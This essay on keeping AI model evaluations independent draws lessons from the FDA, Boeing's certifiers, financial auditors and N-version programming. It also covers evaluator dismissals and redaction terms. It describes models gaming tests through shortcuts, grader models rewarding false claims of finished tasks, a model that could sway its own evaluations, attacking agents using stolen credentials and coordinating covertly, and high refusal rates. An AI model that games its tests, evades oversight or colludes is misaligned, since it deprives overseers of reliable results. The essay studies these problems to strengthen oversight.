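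OpenAI also defended itself by citing its tests of nearly final checkpoints. A former member of its technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. Starting early is sensible because it gives evaluators months they would otherwise lose, but someone still has to show that the released model behaves like the one tested.

A short retest can reveal only large differences between an early checkpoint and the final version. If the early checkpoint showed a fault in 1 of 2,000 conversations and the final version shows it in 1 of 200, a retest of 2,000 conversations would almost certainly reveal the change. If the rate only doubled, the evaluators would expect to see two cases instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

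With hundreds of millions of conversations a week, users will find rare faults faster than any test could, and a gradual release limits how many people a fault reaches first. A developer can also use this to argue for shorter testing. The argument works for faults that users recognise and the company can reverse, but it is a poor reason to shorten tests for cyberattacks or for slow harm to people who think the chatbot is helping them.

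### Rules that protect the time

Several rules could keep a launch date from eating into the tests, and a determined company could get round any one of them.

| Rule | What it prevents | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum test period | Cutting the tests to meet a date | Start counting before the evaluators have working access |
| A clock that restarts when the model changes | Launching a version that nobody tested | Describe every change as minor |
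| A launch date set after the results | Making evaluators argue for a delay | Keep an unofficial date that all the staff know |
| Evaluators whose goals exclude launch dates | Rewarding evaluators for finishing on time | Have them report to someone whose goals include the date |

A minimum evaluation period is the easiest safeguard to check, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers already suggests one. For tests that count failures, a minimum number of graded conversations would be better than a minimum number of days. A company that invests in faster grading could then launch sooner and still learn as much. Expert attacks on the model still need a minimum in days, because a launch deadline doesn't help people think of new ideas faster.

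The FDA can extend its review deadline by three months if a company submits a major amendment during the review. It moved the deadline for Aduhelm from 7 March 2021 to 7 June, then approved the drug on the last day, so extending a deadline does not remove the pressure to meet it.

A developer could decide in advance which tests to restart after each kind of change. Restarting all of them every time would be excessive, and engineers would respond by refusing to fix small faults late in the process. A new reward signal would require restarting every test, while a corrected filter for one kind of request would require restarting only the tests of that filter and a general sample. Someone outside the training team should classify each change, for the same reason that NASA took the power to grant waivers away from the shuttle programme.

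Setting the release date after the evaluation results are in does the most to shift the burden of proof. OpenAI came close to this in July 2025, when Sam Altman postponed the imminent release of an open-weight model without naming a new date. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. Announcing a product without a date is much easier than cancelling one with a date, although marketing staff and business customers will dislike the uncertainty.

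Evaluators without a deadline may take too long. Before 1992, critics attacked the FDA because patients were waiting years for drugs that it eventually approved. A developer could reasonably set a date by which its evaluators must report, provided that they can report "not yet" if they list the tests that remain. The FDA's experience suggests that permission to refuse isn't enough, since the agency could always reject a drug and its approvals still clustered before the deadline. Evaluators' bonuses and promotions should also not depend on how often they finish in time for a launch.

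Cohen and colleagues propose two further remedies for rushed approvals. The first is a limit on how many approvals a regulator can issue in a month, such as twice the monthly average over the previous 11 months. The second is a "holding tank", in which decisions made just before a year-end or holiday get a second review before they take effect. An AI company could use a holding tank for any model approved within a week of a planned event. It would show the model at the event and release it after evaluators who were not involved in the rushed approval had read the results.

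In the earlier example, evaluators found a fault on day four and engineers corrected it by day six. A company that restarts its evaluation period when the model changes would test the new version for six more days and launch after day 12, five days later than planned. If it had announced only that the model was coming that month, nobody outside the company would have known about the delay.

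## Protecting evaluators and their right to report

When an evaluation needs to be restarted, someone has to tell the head of training, and the launch is delayed. Evaluators are less likely to speak up if they expect to lose a promotion, a contract or an invitation to test the next model as a result. Punishing one evaluator may be enough to make the others more reluctant to object. Outsiders would probably not notice, because nobody records the objections that evaluators decide not to make.

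### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. These employees, known as unit members, decide whether designs and test results comply with the safety rules. The FAA used to appoint such people individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. In 2009 it gave the authority to Boeing itself, and Boeing's managers then chose and supervised the unit members.

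Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while they were certifying the 737 MAX. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The second figure is more worrying because a company can deal with pressure only if somebody reports it. A congressional committee made the results public in 2019, after two MAX crashes had killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

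The committee also found that some of the employees acting for the FAA knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA. Nobody has established that fear kept them quiet, and they may have thought that later design work had solved the problem.

In 2020 Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with the work of unit members, the employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning duties that conflict with the certification work. Under a similar rule, AI evaluators could complain if their manager also expected them to fix the model's safeguards before launch, even if no one had threatened or harassed them. The 2020 law also required the FAA to approve new unit members individually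 and give them advisers at the agency.

The problem persisted. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 members of Boeing's unit, and about a third raised concerns, including obstacles to being open with the agency. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, an expert panel appointed under the 2020 law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the panel also found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, which help decide who loses work first when the company cuts staff. A manager can punish someone with a low ranking without threatening them, and can usually give another reason for it.

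In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned production quality, but in one, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the plane did not comply with the standards. This happened about three years after Congress banned such interference. The ban did not prevent the pressure, but the regulator could seek a penalty for it.

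Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks. The agency had issued all of them itself since 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787. Alternating lets the agency compare its own inspectors' findings with Boeing's. An AI developer could similarly alternate between internal and external evaluators for routine updates, and see whether one group objected much less often than the other.

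The 2016 survey would be even easier to copy. A developer could ask its evaluators every year whether anyone had pressed them to change a finding and whether they would feel safe reporting that pressure. In a team of twelve, managers could probably guess who wrote what, so someone outside the company should collect the answers and report the totals to the board.

### Protections for financial auditors

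The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids directors and officers of a listed company, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission's examples of conduct that could break this rule include offering the auditor future contracts, threatening to cancel existing ones, and trying to have a partner removed from the audit for objecting to the company's accounting.

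A developer could put the same list into its contracts with outside evaluators and its rules for managers. The ban on misleading auditors would be as useful as the ban on threats, because a training team could corrupt an evaluation without pressuring anyone, for example by showing evaluators ten good test results and hiding two bad ones.

The act also requires the audit committee to set up a way for employees to complain about accounting confidentially and anonymously. Enron shows why such complaints should not go to the chief executive. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, about the company's accounting. Lay had Enron's usual law firm look into it, although the firm had advised on some of the transactions she was questioning. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron filed for bankruptcy in December.

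A listed American company that changes its auditor must disclose the change publicly within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer that dismissed its head of evaluation could let that person write the same kind of letter.

Employees who expose wrongdoing have often suffered for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States from 1996 to 2004. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed to have been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. Most of these cases began before Sarbanes-Oxley could have helped, and the figure relies on the employees' own accounts. It also leaves out people who complained internally and got the problem fixed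 before it became a public scandal.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, which examined the attack from outside. All three had recently expressed public alarm about the direction of AI development or about OpenAI.

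KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) summarises the accounts that the former employees gave on social media. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

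Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

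OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had each broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders said the breach went further than the three had disclosed in a public letter. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps individual employment matters private.

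OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it or which rule each person broke. METR declined to comment. The former employees' accounts also leave gaps. Wang's account, for example, explains why she was able to open the executive's inbox but doesn't establish whether she was allowed to at the time. Both sides could be partly right, since a manager may enforce a real rule more strictly against a critic. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

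Many outsiders were inclined to believe the researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company dismissed him in 2024 on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his dismissal. The same year, after press reports, OpenAI dropped exit agreements that could have cost former employees their vested equity if they criticised the company. This history is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what happened in October.

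The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His report is second-hand, but the fear is understandable, because the person responsible for talking to METR says he lost his job over those conversations and nobody knows which one was the problem. The safest choice for other employees is to have fewer such conversations.

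In their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help OpenAI if its account is true, because the next employee who broke them could not claim confusion. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research clarified one rule by limiting substantive conversations to authorised employees. Balesni and Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November.

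Before the dismissal of anyone who evaluates models or works with outside evaluators becomes final, a board committee could review it. The company could still suspend the person's access immediately if it suspected a leak. The committee would examine the confidential evidence, compare the case with similar ones, and say publicly whether the evidence supported the stated reason. Some people would still distrust the result, but they would have the committee's finding as well as the conflicting accounts from the company and the person dismissed.

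### Who controls an evaluator's report

Outside evaluators have a similar problem when they publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported in October that, as recently as 5 October, both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

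Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. This gives Anthropic the most control over new evaluators, who have the least reputation to protect them. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

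The terms have varied considerably between evaluations. The terms described below come from accounts by METR (2026), Transluce and Mowshowitz, and from a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

| Evaluation | What the developer controls | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post | METR disclosed that they had to approve it |
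| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system, summer 2026 | The evaluators could publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact it | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential information, and must attest to some of what employees say | How redactions and refused attestations limit Apollo's conclusions |
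| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI can request the redaction of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism is fair. When two reports don't mention redactions, readers cannot assume this means the same thing in both.

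Apollo's attestation rule is the least familiar of these terms. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for two weeks, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for records that independently confirm this, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule guards against publishing a mistake, since the engineer may have misremembered or known only part of the story. But when Apollo asks for a statement, OpenAI also learns that someone has mentioned the monitor. Because the company authorises only certain employees to speak to Apollo, it might easily work out who it was. Apollo could make this harder by asking for statements on many routine matters at the same time.

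Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers. In the United States, an auditor cannot give a clean opinion on the accounts if the client refuses to provide these statements. To give OpenAI a similar reason to answer, Apollo could decide in advance to report a safety claim as unsupported if OpenAI refused to confirm an important point related to it and Apollo could not establish that point independently.

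Transluce can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. This is probably the most valuable publication term in either agreement, because the committee can halt a release and will see evidence that OpenAI keeps from the public. The committee's part-time members will still need enough time and technical help to understand the findings.

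The ban on publishing results for internal-only models covers both good and bad results, so OpenAI cannot use it to remove only the bad ones. But it keeps the public from learning what Transluce found in models that only OpenAI's staff use. A better term would let Transluce publish a model's results once OpenAI releases it, or after a fixed period if OpenAI never does.

### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

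METR's study of Anthropic tested how much a heavily redacted report can tell the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the study's main conclusion, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

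METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Mowshowitz. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. It added that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still considering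 the matter.

His argument is plausible. A method that doubles the speed of research would be valuable to any competitor, and publishing it could also make AI development harder to control. But safety and commercial advantage are both reasons to keep the same details secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

The redactions did not remove all criticism of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". An evaluator who can read both versions can tell the public that the published one is misleading without revealing what is in the private one.

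METR's main finding is a weaker test of Anthropic's willingness to publish bad news. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may have welcomed the news that its research was moving twice as fast. A better test would be a finding that hurt both its reputation for safety and its sales.

The redactions also affected some conclusions more than others. The published report gave an estimate of 1.9 times for the acceleration, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. This is close to METR's overall judgement, so readers can see some of the support for it. METR said it had found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers have much less reason to rely on that conclusion, particularly as METR said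 it was not confident in it.

### Separating secrecy from suppression

A developer may have good reasons to remove a training method, instructions for a biological attack or an unfixed security flaw from an evaluator's report. It should not remove a finding to avoid embarrassment. But the same passage can be both confidential and embarrassing. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

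Apollo's agreement forbids OpenAI from requesting a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "simply" lets OpenAI argue for redacting an unfavorable finding if it has another reason, and it can usually say that the finding is based on confidential data. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, has a stricter rule. Developers can point out confidential business information in its reports, but they have no authority to redact results to conceal a model's performance.

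One test of a redaction is whether the developer would have removed the same detail from a favourable report. If its system cards routinely give the rate at which models deceive users, it has a weak case for calling a worse rate confidential. Another test is whether a less precise version would protect the secret. For example, an evaluator could write that training rewarded deception in "hundreds of tasks" without describing any of them.

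Many secrets also become less important with time. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Evaluators could set a similar deadline for each redaction, when the developer would have to restore the passage or justify keeping it out.

Evaluators also withhold information, mainly to stop developers from training models on their tests. SecureBio reports only summary statistics for this reason, which makes its results harder for a developer to check.

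The usual remedy is to let evaluators say what the developer withheld and how it affected their conclusions. METR's Anthropic report shows that this can work reasonably well, since readers learned that they could not check much of the evidence and Anthropic had to defend its decision in public. But after the monitoring review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions to their summary, so readers had no way to judge how complete it was.

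A note beside each conclusion is more useful than a general warning at the front of a report. In the note, the evaluator could say whether the published evidence supports the conclusion on its own, and whether the non-public evidence made it more or less worried. If the evaluator cannot say even that, it should report that it reached no public conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly does this by trying to mark where non-public evidence informed its conclusions.

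Readers may still give a redacted report too much weight, as people in the coin-jar experiment did with advice from someone with a disclosed conflict of interest. Disclosure also cannot cover material that the developer never showed the evaluator. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive.

The remedy also doesn't cover what evaluators choose to soften or leave out. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the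 report. They stood by their findings and deserve credit for admitting this influence, which no redaction clause would have revealed.

Publishing more than one version of a report can expose some of this softening. When METR (2026) revised its review of the Anthropic risk report in May, it released both the original and the update, with an appendix explaining the differences. Evaluators who cannot publish an early draft could give it to the developer's board committee before the developer's staff comment on it. The committee could then see whether the later changes corrected mistakes or only made the report less critical.

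The threat of losing future work would remain. A developer could reduce it by agreeing to a series of evaluations, including dates, staff and access, before the first one begins. The contract would let the developer end the series early only for listed reasons, such as a proven leak, and an unfavourable report would not be one of them.

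## Shared tools and shared blind spots

A developer that agrees to outside evaluations gets a second opinion on its own tests. That opinion is much less useful if both teams miss the same faults, which can happen even if they have never met. Software engineers measured this problem in the 1980s while testing a popular method for making programs more reliable.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

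In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The computer runs every version and accepts the majority answer. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that a majority of the versions would rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been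 through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied each other, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

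The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process and tested too little. In their own study of six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, from around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the Los Angeles study had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics had since run 20 versions of a program on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent.

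Knight and Leveson made the stronger statistical argument, but their experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. According to the figures in their reply, a single version failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, and a group of three failed on about 0.004 per cent. Voting reduced failures substantially, though much less than independence would have predicted, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions were useless.

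The reply also cites a 1988 study of eight programs, in which Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made several versions fail together. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense, since people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

### What correlation does to a second review

If two reviews of a model each miss 20 per cent of its faults and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If their errors are correlated, the chance is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each review's chance of missing a fault and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent.

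| Correlation between misses | Faults that both reviews miss, per 100 | Extra faults that the second review catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other. For example, a model might have 30 faults, of which 20 are so easy that every reviewer finds them and ten are so hard that each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of missing any one of them. Two reviewers would each miss six of the 30 faults on average, or 20 per cent, and 3.6 faults, or 12 per cent, would be missed by both. That is a correlation of 0.5, and it comes entirely from some faults being harder to find than others.

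A less skilled second reviewer can be the better choice if their errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults, such a second reviewer who misses 40 per cent would leave 8 per cent undetected. A second reviewer who misses only 20 per cent, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, would leave 12 per cent.

Nobody has published a figure for the correlation between the faults a developer's training team misses and those its evaluators miss. A developer could estimate it by training models with known faults and giving them to both teams. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find that objective. With a few dozen planted faults instead of one, the company could count how often two teams missed the same ones.

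### Where trainers and evaluators overlap

The most obvious shared tool is the grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers. Developers use graders both to produce rewards during training and to score tests afterwards, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. A grader's mistakes do much more damage when the same grader is used for both. Suppose it tends to give high scores to answers that confidently claim a task is finished, even when it isn't. Training will reward these false claims, and the evaluation will then count them as successes. Even if the evaluators work separately from the training team and report to the board, they will make almost exactly the same errors on this point.

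Grader models may also favour their own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices of grader models with those of people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 per cent higher than human judges did, and an early Claude model about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of the bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested models on summaries of news articles and found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

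*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that graders also gave higher scores to other models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' capability. Some self-preference is harmless, because a strong model's answers may really be better. These studies used models that are now old, so they show that the bias exists but not how large it is in the graders of late 2026.

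Evaluators may also share the training team's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. If the harness is weak, everyone who uses it can miss the same ability. In one automated test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with Anthropic's standard one. Two teams using the standard harness would have agreed on a score much too low.

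OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, the company's own harness. This is sensible because an evaluator with a poor harness will underestimate the model, and many users will run it in Codex. But if evaluators run only the baseline, Codex's weaknesses will limit their results. The UK's AI Security Institute went further with GPT-5.5 and used Codex to build a custom harness for its attacks.

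The scorer can also overstate a model's ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours. Another team that ran the same tasks with the same scorer would also have arrived at about 13 hours.

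Shared assumptions about threats are harder to notice than shared software. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that it had a limited understanding of who might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons and what help they would need, partly because it could not get some of the relevant information. An outside evaluator that starts from Anthropic's list of threats will have the same gap. A government institute with access to intelligence reports might not have it, which is a good reason to let the institute write its own list.

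### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

The model under evaluation may itself become one of the shared tools. Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that a misaligned model could influence the systems designed to measure it.

Anthropic did not think the risk was significant in this case. It believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But that finding came partly from evaluations of the kind the model had helped to repair, so it is weakest in the case that would matter most, where the model had such goals and was good at hiding them.

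A mistake is more likely than sabotage. A model fixing a crashing test might make the scorer too lenient, and a tired engineer might accept the change. Anthropic warned that teams short of time may accept code they do not fully understand. The error would then end up in the report that Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team critiques. The team could check every argument in the report and still miss the error unless it reran the tests or read the code.

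Outside reviewers can also inherit such an error. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, its public evidence included that report and the system card. METR also used its own measurements of the model, which protect better against a fault in Anthropic's software.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a post that compares AI testing with NASA's moon programme, proposes letting developers use a model as capable as the one under test only if they document their reasons and have them independently reviewed. A separate team would also have to check the affected software with a different model or without AI. Following this rule for every small repair would be slow, and engineers would probably start to evade it. Limiting it to the code that scores answers or decides which results count would take much less work and still cover the most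 dangerous changes.

### AI agents as investigators

The reviewers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face depended on AI even more heavily. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report working at OpenAI for six days in total, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels, which would take one person 27 years to read at a novel a day.

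The three investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied. They admitted in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones noted. The agents sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. In one case, an agent failed to make clear that an attacker's use of stolen credentials was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval "from the board", which was an unauthorised message board the attacking agents used to coordinate.

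The second review made the account worse, as can happen when judgements are highly correlated. According to a reader's comment on the forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. They saw no sign that either agent had deliberately understated the deception. This is only partly reassuring, because sincere errors in the same direction are just as hard for a second agent to correct.

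AI readers can still be useful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The investigators had 1,300 long transcripts and six days, so without AI readers they would realistically have left most of the record unread. They could have reduced the overlap by having another developer's model read some of the same transcripts. Commenters asked whether OpenAI had allowed this, but the published report did not make that clear.

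### Remedies and their costs

Four remedies would reduce different parts of the overlap.

| Remedy | What it can expose | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grader from another developer | A grader's preference for its own style of answer | Mistakes common to most strong models | Confidential answers may reach a competitor |
| People regrade a random sample | Mistakes that every grader model makes | Rare faults outside the sample | Specialists' time |
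| Evaluators write tests before seeing the training team's | Gaps in the training team's tests | Faults that neither team imagines | Duplicated work |
| A rival developer tests the model | One company's habits and assumptions | Assumptions common to the industry | Competitors have to trust each other |

Changing the grader is the easiest of these. A developer worried about leaks could run an openly available model on its own computers. Even a somewhat weaker grader could catch more of the remaining faults if it made different errors. But models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even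 when different companies had built them.

Human regrading avoids that problem and takes modest effort. Suppose 5 per cent of the answers a grader passes are wrong. If two specialists split 300 passed answers and took ten minutes on each, they would work 25 hours apiece and could expect to find about 15 errors, enough to show that the grader needs work. For a fault that appears in 1 of every 2,000 answers, however, the sample would have only a 14 per cent chance of including an example. The specialists could also review answers on which two graders disagree, but they should include some on which the graders agree, because any errors the graders share will be among those.

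Evaluators who write their tests before seeing the training team's can also estimate how many faults both teams have missed. Suppose the training team finds 20 faults, the evaluators find 15, and ten appear on both lists. The evaluators found half of the training team's faults, so if the two searches were independent, they probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. If the teams have the same blind spots, more than five remain, and a large overlap between the lists can make a model look safer than it is. Once the evaluators have their own list, they should read the training team's, since its members may know about weaknesses that outsiders would not think to test.

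OpenAI and Anthropic tried the fourth remedy in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal alignment tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. In findings published that August, Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in its hallucination tests, while its own reasoning models refused far less often but made more false statements. Anthropic also found that models from both companies sometimes validated the beliefs of simulated users who seemed delusional.

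Each developer's models thus faced tests that the developer had not written. But the companies had less experience with each other's models than with their own, which makes direct comparisons unreliable, and Anthropic relied partly on Claude to run and score its tests. Many of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so the two companies' ideas about risk are probably closer than those of two randomly chosen developers. Each company also knew that the other would publish findings about its models, which could encourage both to be polite.

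All the models were already public, so no launch depended on the results. Extending the exercise to release candidates would give a competitor access to an unreleased product. Instead, each developer could give its private tests to a body such as the AI Security Institute, which would run them on a rival's release candidate and report the results to the rival without revealing the questions.

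## Rules and standards that require independence

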